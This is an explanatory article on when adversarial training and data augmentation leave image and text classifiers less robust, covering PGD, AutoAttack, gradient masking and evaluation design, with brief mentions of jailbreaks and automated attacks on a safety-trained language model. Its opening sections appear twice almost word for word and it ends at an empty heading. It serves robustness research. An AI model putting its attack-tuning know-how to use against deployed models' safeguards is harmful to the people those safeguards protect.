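# When adversarial training and data augmentation make models less robust, and the role of tuning

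## What adversarial training and data augmentation do, and what counts as making a model worse

Adversarial training and data augmentation are two ways of training a machine-learning model to be harder to fool. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model while it is still learning and trains it to answer the attacked inputs correctly. In data augmentation, the developer adds altered, mixed or generated copies of the training data (such as a mirrored or noisy photograph) without attacking the model. Either method can make a model harder to fool, make it easier to fool than it would have been without the method, or help less than it could have because the settings were poor. A single disappointing number isn't enough to tell whether the method did harm or just helped less than it could have. The difference matters because the first may call for giving up the method, while the second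 calls for better settings.

### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, without changing the right answer. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started with a photograph of a panda that the image classifier GoogLeNet labelled correctly. They moved every pixel value up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. People can't see the difference, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered photograph "gibbon".

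The damage comes from the direction of the changes. For each pixel, Goodfellow and colleagues worked out whether raising or lowering it would increase the model's loss (the number that training reduces, which is large when the answer is wrong) and moved it that way. Suppose a model multiplies $n$ inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. Because an image has so many pixels, changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the total. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and still got correct labels on 51%. Tailored changes roughly a sixteenth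 as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

Nobody can defend against every conceivable change, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Without one, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The attacker's knowledge ranges from full access to the model and its defences, called "white-box", to none. White-box attacks are the strongest, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives this as the reason most evaluations assume them. The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. For images, it is commonly the most that any one pixel value may change. Much of this research uses CIFAR-10, a collection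 of small colour photographs in ten classes, for which the usual budget is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

Clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test inputs that a model answers correctly, and robust accuracy is the percentage it still answers correctly under a stated attack. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy can differ greatly. In *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019) report that standard training, which uses only unattacked data, reached 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, while adversarial training reached 87.3% and 45.8%.

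Robust accuracy is always measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack lowers it. One adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack, all with the same perturbation budget. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on true robust accuracy. For this reason, researchers now favour stricter sets of attacks such as AutoAttack. They also check for gradient masking, in which the attack's search method fails on a model that other methods can still easily fool.

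### How adversarial training works

That last network comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose formulation became the reference point for later work. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the data as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

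$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input with correct answer $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$; $\delta$ is a change to the input; $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes within the budget; and $L$ is the loss. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the allowed change that does the most damage. In the outer minimum, the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low even under that change. This formulation is attractive because no attack within the budget could succeed if the solution had a loss near zero.

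No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which improves the altered input in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the attack starts it at a random value, 103. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the first two steps take the pixel to 105 and 107. The third takes it to 109, the projection returns it to 108, and it stays there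 for the remaining steps.

In each step of adversarial training, the program takes a small batch of training images and, holding the weights fixed, runs PGD on each image against the current model. It then computes the loss on the attacked images with their original, correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. Each update changes the model slightly, so the program has to find new attacks for the next batch. With seven PGD steps, this takes eight times as many gradient computations as standard training.

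Danskin's theorem guarantees that adjusting the weights against one particular attack reduces the worst-case loss, provided the function is smooth and the attack is the worst possible. The usual neural networks are not smooth in the required sense, and PGD only approximates the worst case, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge. They went ahead on empirical grounds. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and PGD runs from many random starting points ended at very similar losses, which suggests that PGD had not missed much worse attacks of this kind.

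Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and two groups had applied versions of it to neural networks before them. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into training, but their slow attack made experiments time-consuming. Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical a year later with a single-step attack, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, and a training loss that weighted clean and attacked images equally. On handwritten digits, error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues mainly added a stronger, multi-step attack, PGD. They found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget learned to handle those attacks but had no robustness to PGD.

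Developers of today's general-purpose models use a looser version of the same loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as constructing attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to do what it was trained to refuse), and training the model to handle them appropriately. Developers have no well-defined set $\mathcal{S}$ to search and can train only against failures they have examples of, so attackers keep finding new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense" but also credits developers' work on robustness with greatly increasing the effort an attack takes.

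### What data augmentation does differently

In data augmentation, the developer chooses a family of alterations before training, and the training program picks from it at random, regardless of which alterations the model currently handles badly. Szegedy and colleagues criticised the usual image deformations because their distribution stays the same throughout training. Augmentation also differs from adversarial training in its aim. Developers usually augment with changes that they expect in use, such as an object standing a little further to the left, whereas adversarial changes hardly ever occur by accident.

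Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of digit classifier on random noise with the same budget as their attack, once moving each pixel by exactly $\epsilon$ up or down and once by a random amount up to $\epsilon$. Under the one-step attack, the error rate was 86.2% for the first model and 90.4% for the second, compared with 89.4% for a model trained with neither noise nor adversarial examples and 17.9% for adversarial training. Noise helped so little because random nudges tend to cancel out. Most noisy copies are hardly more difficult than the original, so the model learns little from them about the direction the attack uses. The one-point difference between 90.4% and 89.4% is too small to call damage, since each figure is a single result.

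Adversarial training and data augmentation are often used together. Mądry and colleagues, for example, applied random crops and flips to the CIFAR-10 images before attacking them. Measuring the effect of augmentation on such a model requires comparing it with a model trained adversarially without augmentation. A comparison with standard training would wrongly attribute the effect of the attacks to augmentation.

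### How a model can resist attacks better and still lose robustness

An attack on a given input can succeed for two reasons. The model may have had the wrong answer before anyone touched the input, or it may have had the right answer and the attack changed it. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, turn this into a bound:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{standard error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

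Standard error is the error on unattacked inputs. Susceptibility is the chance that an attack within the budget changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Their sum can exceed the robust error because it counts an input twice if the model gets it wrong and an attack can also change the answer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) avoids the double counting by replacing susceptibility with "boundary error", which counts only inputs that the model answers correctly until attacked. Standard error and boundary error add up to exactly the robust error.

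Adversarial training pushes susceptibility down. It can also push standard error up, and nothing forces the first effect to be the larger. Take 100 test images and some invented numbers. Before adversarial training, the model gets 5 images wrong with no attack, and an attack can change its answer on 30, of which 28 were right. Its robust error is 5 + 28 = 33%. After training, an attack can change only 22 answers. But the model now gets 20 images wrong with no attack, and 18 of the 22 changeable answers were right, so its robust error is 20 + 18 = 38%. The model is steadier than it was, and the attacker does better against it. (The bound would have given 35% and 42%.)

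A model can easily reach a susceptibility of zero by giving the same answer to every input. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks do this when trained against PGD. With ten equally common classes, such a network has a robust error of 90%. Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which the constant answer is nonetheless the robust choice. The correct label alternates in stripes so narrow that a perturbation within the budget can move any point into a stripe with the opposite label. A classifier that makes no errors on unperturbed inputs therefore has a robust error of 100%, while the constant one has 50%. Raghunathan and colleagues object that the usual invisible perturbations don't change the correct answer, so real problems need not contain this conflict between accuracy and robustness. I find that persuasive for cases like the well-known image of a panda that a network labels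 a gibbon after an invisible change.

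## What adversarial training and data augmentation do, and what counts as making a model worse

Adversarial training and data augmentation are two training methods meant to make a machine-learning model harder to fool. In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model during training and trains it to respond correctly to the attacked inputs. In data augmentation, the developer adds altered, mixed or generated copies of the training data, such as mirrored or noisy photographs, without attacking the model. Either method can work as intended, help less than it could because of poor settings, or leave the model easier to fool than it would have been without the method. A single disappointing number doesn't show whether the method did harm or was just poorly tuned, and the remedy might be to give up the method in the first case but to improve the settings in the second.

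### Adversarial examples and how to count them

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives a well-known one, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). The researchers took a photograph of a panda that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, labelled correctly, and moved every pixel value up or down by about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. People see no difference between the two images, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered one "gibbon".

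The damage comes from the direction of the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the model's loss (the number that training is meant to reduce, which is large when the answer is wrong) and moved the pixel that way. Suppose a model only multiplies $n$ inputs by weights and adds up the results. If the weights have average size $m$ and each input moves by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the total moves by $\epsilon m n$. An image has so many pixels that changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the output. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", compared random and tailored changes on handwritten digits. When random noise made the digits hard for people to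 read, 51% were still labeled correctly. Tailored changes roughly a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero.

No defence can cover every possible change, so a claim of robustness needs a threat model, which states what the attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows about the model. Without one, a proposed defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute, according to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). The attacker's knowledge can range from none to full access to the model and its defences, which is called "white-box" access. White-box attacks are the strongest, which is why most evaluations assume them, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). The limit on the size of the change is called the perturbation budget, written $\epsilon$. For images, it is commonly the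 most that any one pixel value may change. The usual budget is 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes that much of this research uses.

A model's clean accuracy is the percentage of unattacked test inputs it answers correctly, and its robust accuracy is the percentage it still answers correctly under a stated attack. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Clean and robust accuracy can differ widely. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) reports that on CIFAR-10, standard training, which uses only unattacked data, reached 95.2% clean accuracy and 3.5% robust accuracy, while adversarial training reached 87.3% and 45.8%.

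Robust accuracy is measured against a particular attack, and a stronger attack lowers it. With the same perturbation budget, one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 56.1% of images correctly under a one-step attack, 50.0% under a seven-step attack and 45.8% under a twenty-step attack. The measured accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true robust accuracy. For this reason, researchers now favour stricter sets of attacks such as AutoAttack, and they check for gradient masking, in which a model blocks the attack's search method but is still easy to fool by other means.

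### How adversarial training works

That last network comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose formulation became the reference point for later work. Ordinary training looks for the weights $\theta$ that make the average loss on the data as small as possible. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside the average:

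$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an input from the data $\mathcal{D}$ and $y$ its correct answer; $\delta$ is a change to the input; $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the budget allows; and $L$ is the loss. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging allowed change. The outer minimum is the developer's problem of finding weights for which even that change does little damage. This formulation is attractive because a solution with a loss near zero would mean that no attack within the budget could succeed.

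No one can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so training uses an approximate attack. The standard choice is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which improves the altered input in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel, the direction that raises the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest allowed value. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a budget of 8 on CIFAR-10. Suppose a pixel has the value 100 and the attack randomly starts it at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the pixel moves to 105, to 107, and then to 109, which the projection reduces to 108, where it stays.

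In each step of adversarial training, the program takes a small batch of training images and runs PGD on each one against the current model, holding the weights fixed. It then computes the loss on the attacked images with their original, correct labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This changes the model slightly, so the program has to find new attacks for the next batch. With seven attack steps, each training step takes eight gradient computations, compared with one in standard training.

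Danskin's theorem guarantees that adjusting the weights against one particular attack reduces the worst-case loss if the function is smooth and the attack is the worst possible. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the usual neural networks are not smooth in the required sense and that PGD only approximates the worst case. They justified the method empirically. The loss on attacked images fell steadily during training, and PGD runs from many random starting points ended at very similar losses, which suggests that there were no much worse attacks of this kind left to find.

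Mądry and colleagues trace the min-max form back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and two groups had already applied versions of it to neural networks. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues mixed a constantly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into training, but their attack was slow and experiments took a lot of computation. Goodfellow and colleagues made the method practical a year later with a single-step attack, $x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L)$, and a training loss that weighted clean and attacked images equally. On handwritten digits, error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues mainly added a stronger, multi-step attack, PGD. They found that networks trained on one-step attacks with a large budget had learned to handle those attacks but had no robustness to PGD.

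Developers of today's general-purpose models use a looser version of the same loop. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as constructing attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse), and training the model to handle them appropriately. Developers have no well-defined set $\mathcal{S}$ to search and can train only against failures they have examples of, so attackers keep finding new ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls adversarial training "a standard but flawed defense", but also says that developers' work on robustness has greatly increased the effort an attack takes.

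### What data augmentation does differently

In data augmentation, the developer chooses a family of alterations before training, and the training program picks from it at random, regardless of what the model currently gets wrong. Szegedy and colleagues criticised the usual image deformations because they come from the same distribution throughout training. Data augmentation also differs from adversarial training in its aim. People usually augment with changes that they expect to meet in use, such as an object standing a little further to the left, whereas an adversarial change hardly ever occurs by accident.

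Goodfellow and colleagues trained the same kind of digit classifier on random noise with the same per-pixel limit, $\epsilon$, as their attack. For one model, the noise moved each pixel randomly up or down by exactly $\epsilon$, and for another, by a random amount up to $\epsilon$. Under the one-step attack, these models had error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, compared with 89.4% for a model trained with neither noise nor adversarial examples and 17.9% for an adversarially trained one. The noise did little because random nudges tend to cancel out. Most noisy copies are hardly more difficult than the original, so the model learns little from them about the one direction that hurts it. The 90.4% is nominally worse than no treatment, but a one-point difference between single measurements is too small to count as damage.

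The two methods are often used together. Mądry and colleagues applied random crops and flips to the CIFAR-10 images as well as adversarial perturbations. Measuring the effect of augmentation on such a model requires comparing it with a model trained adversarially without augmentation. A comparison with standard training would attribute the effect of adversarial training to augmentation.

### How a model can become steadier and still lose robustness

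An attack on a given input can succeed for two reasons. The model may have had the wrong answer before anyone touched the input, or it may have had the right answer and the attack changed it. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, turn this into a bound:

$$\text{robust error} \;\le\; \text{standard error} + \text{susceptibility}$$

Standard error is the error on unattacked inputs. Susceptibility is the chance that an attack within the budget changes the model's answer, whether or not that answer was right. Their sum can exceed the robust error, which is the error under attack, because it counts an input twice if the model gets it wrong and an attack can also change the answer. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) avoids the double counting by replacing susceptibility with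 "boundary error", which counts only inputs that the model gets right without an attack and wrong under one. Standard error plus boundary error equals robust error.

Adversarial training pushes susceptibility down. It can also push standard error up, and nothing forces the first effect to be the larger. Take 100 test images and some invented numbers. Before adversarial training, the model gets 5 images wrong with no attack, and an attack can change its answer on 30, of which 28 were right. Its robust error is 5 + 28 = 33%. After training, an attack can change only 22 answers. But the model now gets 20 images wrong with no attack, and 18 of the 22 changeable answers were right, so its robust error is 20 + 18 = 38%. The model changes its mind less often than it did, and the attacker does better against it. (The bound would have given 35% and 42%.)

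A model that gives the same answer to every input has a susceptibility of zero. Mądry and colleagues saw small networks become constant in this way when trained against PGD. With ten equally common classes, such a network has a robust error of 90%. Zhang and colleagues constructed a toy problem in which a constant answer is still the more robust choice. The correct label alternates in stripes so narrow that every point is within the perturbation budget of a point with the opposite label. A classifier with no standard error therefore has a robust error of 100%, while a constant one has 50%. Raghunathan and colleagues object that the usual invisible perturbations don't change the correct answer, so real problems need not contain this conflict between standard and robust error. Their objection seems right for tasks such as telling pandas from gibbons.

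Clarysse and colleagues found a real case like the invented one when they trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on only 20 photographs, with an attacker who could darken or brighten the bird. As they raised the training budget, susceptibility fell slightly, but standard error rose much more, so robust error rose too. At test time they searched the whole permitted range of brightness in 65 steps, so a weak attack can't explain the result. They also chose the learning rate and weight decay of every run by its robust error on held-out data, so the adversarially trained models had settings that suited them. The effect depended on scarce data, and with enough photographs adversarial training helped. They also prove that the effect occurs in a simple linear model trained on few examples.

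### Harm and shortfall

The waterbirds are a case of harm because the treated model is less robust than the same model without the method, under the same attack. In a shortfall, the treated model is more robust than an untreated one, but less robust than it would have been with better tuning. A drop in clean accuracy alone is neither harm nor shortfall. The "hurt" in the title of Raghunathan and colleagues' paper refers to a drop in clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, in a comparison where robust accuracy rose more than tenfold.

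Telling harm from shortfall takes three models. The robust accuracies below are invented, and each column is a separate imaginary project.

| | Shortfall | Harm that tuning does not undo | Harm that tuning undoes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 4% | 40% | 40% |
| Treated, badly tuned | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Treated, well tuned | 36% | 36% | 55% |

The badly tuned run scores 30% in every column. A developer who compares only the two treated models sees a six-point improvement in each of the first two columns, and can't tell that in the second it would have been best to leave the method out. A developer who compares the badly tuned run only with the untreated model sees a ten-point loss in each of the last two columns, and in the third would reject a method that could have gained fifteen points. The untreated model also needs decent settings, because a carelessly trained one makes a harmful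 method look helpful.

Tuning here covers the learning rate and its schedule, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size, the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes), the strength of the training attack and the point at which training stops. These choices can matter as much as the method under study. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained one CIFAR-10 network adversarially with several optimisers and tested the results with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 48.51% with SGD with momentum and 42.39% with AdamW, both common choices. They warn that people may blame such losses on the method itself. Both figures come from adversarially trained networks, so they can't show whether the training reduced robustness, but an untreated CIFAR-10 network in a separate experiment managed only 3.5%. The comparison is rough because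 the experiments differ, but the AdamW result is so far above 3.5% that the six-point gap must reflect a smaller gain from adversarial training rather than harm caused by it.

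## Setting up a test that can detect harm

The optimiser comparison by Pang and colleagues did not include an untreated network. Including one is easy at the start of a project but awkward at the end, when the developer has to go back and tune a model that nobody plans to use.

### What to measure before robust training starts

The first thing to build is a model with standard training, on the same data and with the same architecture, and with as much tuning as the treated model will get. That means trying a similar number of learning rates and weight decays and choosing among the runs in the same way, by robust accuracy on held-out data. (If every untreated run scores near zero under attack, clean accuracy has to decide.)

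Both models then face the same attacks with the same perturbation budget. The attacks need tuning too, separately for each model. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, list poor settings and too few steps among the reasons a good attack can fail. When they compared attacks, they tried up to 96 settings for a single attack and repeated each run five times. They also collected robustness claims that failed when other researchers tested them. For example, the developers of logit pairing, a variant of adversarial training, claimed 27.9% robust accuracy on small ImageNet photographs, but other researchers reduced it to 0.6%.

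Two training runs with identical settings give different models, because the starting weights and the order of the data are random. A single run of each method therefore can't support a claim about a difference of two or three points. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, ran every attack on a language model with ten random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals. Repeating only the attack, however, leaves out the variation between training runs. The margin of error also depends on the size of the test set. If true robust accuracy is 50%, the margin is about three points either way with 1,000 inputs and about one point with 10,000. Wang and Lin (2025), in *Tougher Text, Smarter Models*, criticise testing text classifiers on a small part of the test set and recommend using all of it.

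Some of the attacks in the test should be absent from training. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, trained a text classifier on examples from one attack. Its accuracy rose from 20.1% to 37.4% under that attack, but by only 3 to 6 points under three others. Mądry and colleagues found that training on one-step attacks can carry over even less to other attacks. Researchers call a sudden failure of this kind catastrophic overfitting. Training can even lower one attack's success rate while raising another's. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared the language model Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra safety training. One automated attack succeeded less often on the safety-trained version (75% against 98%), and another succeeded almost twice as often (67% against 36%).

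Clean accuracy belongs in the same table as robust accuracy, partly because attack success rates can mislead without it. Suppose an evaluator attacks only the inputs that a model already answers correctly. An untreated model with 95% clean and 40% robust accuracy loses 55 of every 95 correct answers, an attack success rate of 58%. A treated model with 80% clean and 36% robust accuracy loses 44 of every 80, or 55%. The treated model has a lower attack success rate even though its robust accuracy is also lower. Similarly, Wang and Lin left generative models such as Llama3-8B out of their benchmark because these models did so poorly on the unattacked classification tasks that a low attack success rate would have meant little.

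### How a defence that does nothing can look like a gain

Defensive distillation was once a promising defence. The developer trains a network, then trains a second network of the same size to reproduce the first one's probabilities. In both rounds of training, the developer divides the network's logits (its raw scores for each class) by a constant called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. After training, the developer sets the temperature back to 1.

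Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, tested the defence on handwritten digits at a temperature of 100. An existing attack succeeded only 0.45% of the time. After they changed the attack slightly, mainly by dividing the logits by 100 again, it succeeded 96.4% of the time. The modified attack succeeded 86% of the time against a network with no defence. Carlini and Wagner point out that this comparison isn't entirely fair, because they had designed the changes to beat distilled networks. They conclude only that distillation gave no extra security, not that it did harm. An attack tuned for only one of the models being compared can make a defence look harmful when it isn't, just as a weak attack can make it look effective.

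Large logits also defeat attacks that follow the gradient of the loss, such as PGD, and simple arithmetic explains why. Take a classifier with two classes, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the logit of the right class and that of the wrong one. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, and its slope are

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{-\Delta}\right), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\frac{1}{1+e^{\Delta}} \approx -e^{-\Delta}$$

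The program finds the gradient for a pixel by multiplying this slope by the pixel's effect on the gap. With a gap of 10, the slope is only about $4.5\times10^{-5}$, but PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so the attack works normally. With a gap of 200, the slope is about $10^{-87}$. The smallest positive number that single-precision arithmetic can hold is about $10^{-45}$, so the computer stores zero. The sign of zero is zero, so no pixel changes. The attack stays at its random starting point, and the evaluator records the image as robust.

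This can happen without any change in the model's answers. Multiplying every logit by 20 turns a gap of 10 into a gap of 200 but doesn't change the ranking of the classes, so the model gives the same answers and has the same adversarial examples. In the distilled network, the average size of the logits had grown from 5.8 to 482, and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a longer paper by the same pair, reports that the gradient became zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

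Numerical errors damage the gradient well before the logit gap reaches 200. From a gap of about 17, the computed probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1, which removes the part of the gradient that would lower that class's logit. From about 104, the whole gradient is zero. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, analyse both kinds of error and propose rescaling the logits at every step of the attack to keep the gap at the size where the errors do the least damage. For two classes, the best gap under their formula is about 1.3.

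The distilled network is a case of gradient masking, and large logits are only one cause. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) describe defences that mask gradients with steps that have no usable derivative, with randomness, or with computations so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes. They examined nine defences from the machine-learning conference ICLR 2018 that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six completely and one partly. The PGD-based adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, showed no sign of masking and kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

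### Confidence as false robustness

Robust training can produce the same illusion by accident. Raina and colleagues studied this illusion in text classifiers, using three common models, several datasets and four attacks that alter words or characters. Their main example is DeBERTa, a language model they trained to label film reviews as positive or negative. They first rescaled the logits of a classifier with standard training, which made it extremely overconfident or underconfident without changing any of its answers. They also tried DDi, a published variant of adversarial training that had shown promise on images.

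To remove the illusion, they rescaled the logits to a sensible range, attacked the rescaled copy of the model, and tested the original model on the resulting texts. They chose one scale to make the confidence on held-out data as accurate as possible and another to make an attack succeed as often as possible. The last column below gives the lower of the two results.

| Classifier | Average confidence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | After rescaling |
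|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 97.1% | 89.0% | 20.4% | not applied |
| Same, made overconfident | 99.98% | 89.0% | 59.3% | 20.5% |
| Same, made underconfident | 50.00007% | 89.0% | 25.2% | 20.9% |
| DDi adversarial training | 99.97% | 87.9% | 61.1% | 22.2% |

DDi seemed to triple accuracy under attack, a gain of 41 points, but less than two points of that gain remained after rescaling. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence to one implementation detail, a step that normalises the gradients during training. Adding that step to standard training, without adversarial examples, raised the apparent accuracy under attack to 53.0%, and rescaling brought it back to 21.4%.

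These attacks search by trying changes and checking how the model's confidence responds. If confidence stays at 99.9% or higher whatever the change, the search gets almost no information about which changes help. This is why masking can also defeat attacks that never compute a gradient. Clean accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, since it barely moved in any row of the table. Ordinary adversarial training with PGD, which left confidence at a normal 97.6%, reached 26.7% accuracy under the same attack, so some of the gains in this experiment seem real, though much smaller than the false ones.

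### When a false gain hides real harm

Masking can also reverse the sign of a result. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, combined adversarial training with a defence that adds random noise inside a network. Under ten-step PGD with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale, an adversarially trained image classifier had 50.9% robust accuracy without the noise and 60.6% with it. Clean accuracy was also higher with the noise.

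Each pass through a noisy network gives a slightly different gradient, so the direction PGD followed was partly random. When Popovic and colleagues repeated the attack with the gradient averaged over 25 passes, robust accuracy fell to 44.5%, which was 6.4 points lower than without the noise. In all sixteen combinations of network, noise type and budget they tested, the noise appeared to improve robustness under plain PGD but reduced it under the averaged attack.

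### What AutoAttack and adaptive attacks add

PGD has a fixed step size, which someone has to choose, and it usually follows the cross-entropy loss, with the weakness described above. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack to remove both problems. It combines four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

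- a version of PGD that starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls, and restarts from the best point so far
- the same method with a different loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the answer
- Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients

In its basic form, the different loss is

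$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}$$

where $z_y$ is the logit of the right class and $z_{\pi_1}$ and $z_{\pi_3}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies the top and the bottom by 100, so the loss stays the same and overconfidence offers no protection. For one CIFAR-10 model with 81.3% clean accuracy, the cross-entropy version of the attack left 79.7% robust accuracy and the full AutoAttack left 40.2%. (The model's developers had not been fooled. They had reported 43.2%.)

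Croce and Hein retested 49 published models with AutoAttack and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 for 8. Using different kinds of attack mattered. On another CIFAR-10 model, FAB failed on every image, the two versions of PGD reduced robust accuracy to 40.0% and 32.3%, and Square Attack reduced it to 20.4%. Together, the four attacks reduced it to 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% that the developers had reported.

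Croce and Hein present AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its four attacks are fixed, so a new defence may happen to block them all. For randomised models, they had to modify it to average over repeated passes. Yu and colleagues cite evidence that it still overstates the robustness of defences that combine several networks. The next step is an adaptive attack, in which the evaluator works out why the defence might stop existing attacks and designs a new one to get around it. Dividing the distilled network's logits by 100 is a simple example.

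Developers often test their own defences with adaptive attacks but stop too soon. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose developers had already tried such attacks. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and they conclude that this kind of testing can't be automated. So AutoAttack is suited to routine comparison during development, but for the final comparison a person should try to break the treated model. Any new attack that person finds should get the same tuning against the untreated model.

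### Why language models are harder to test

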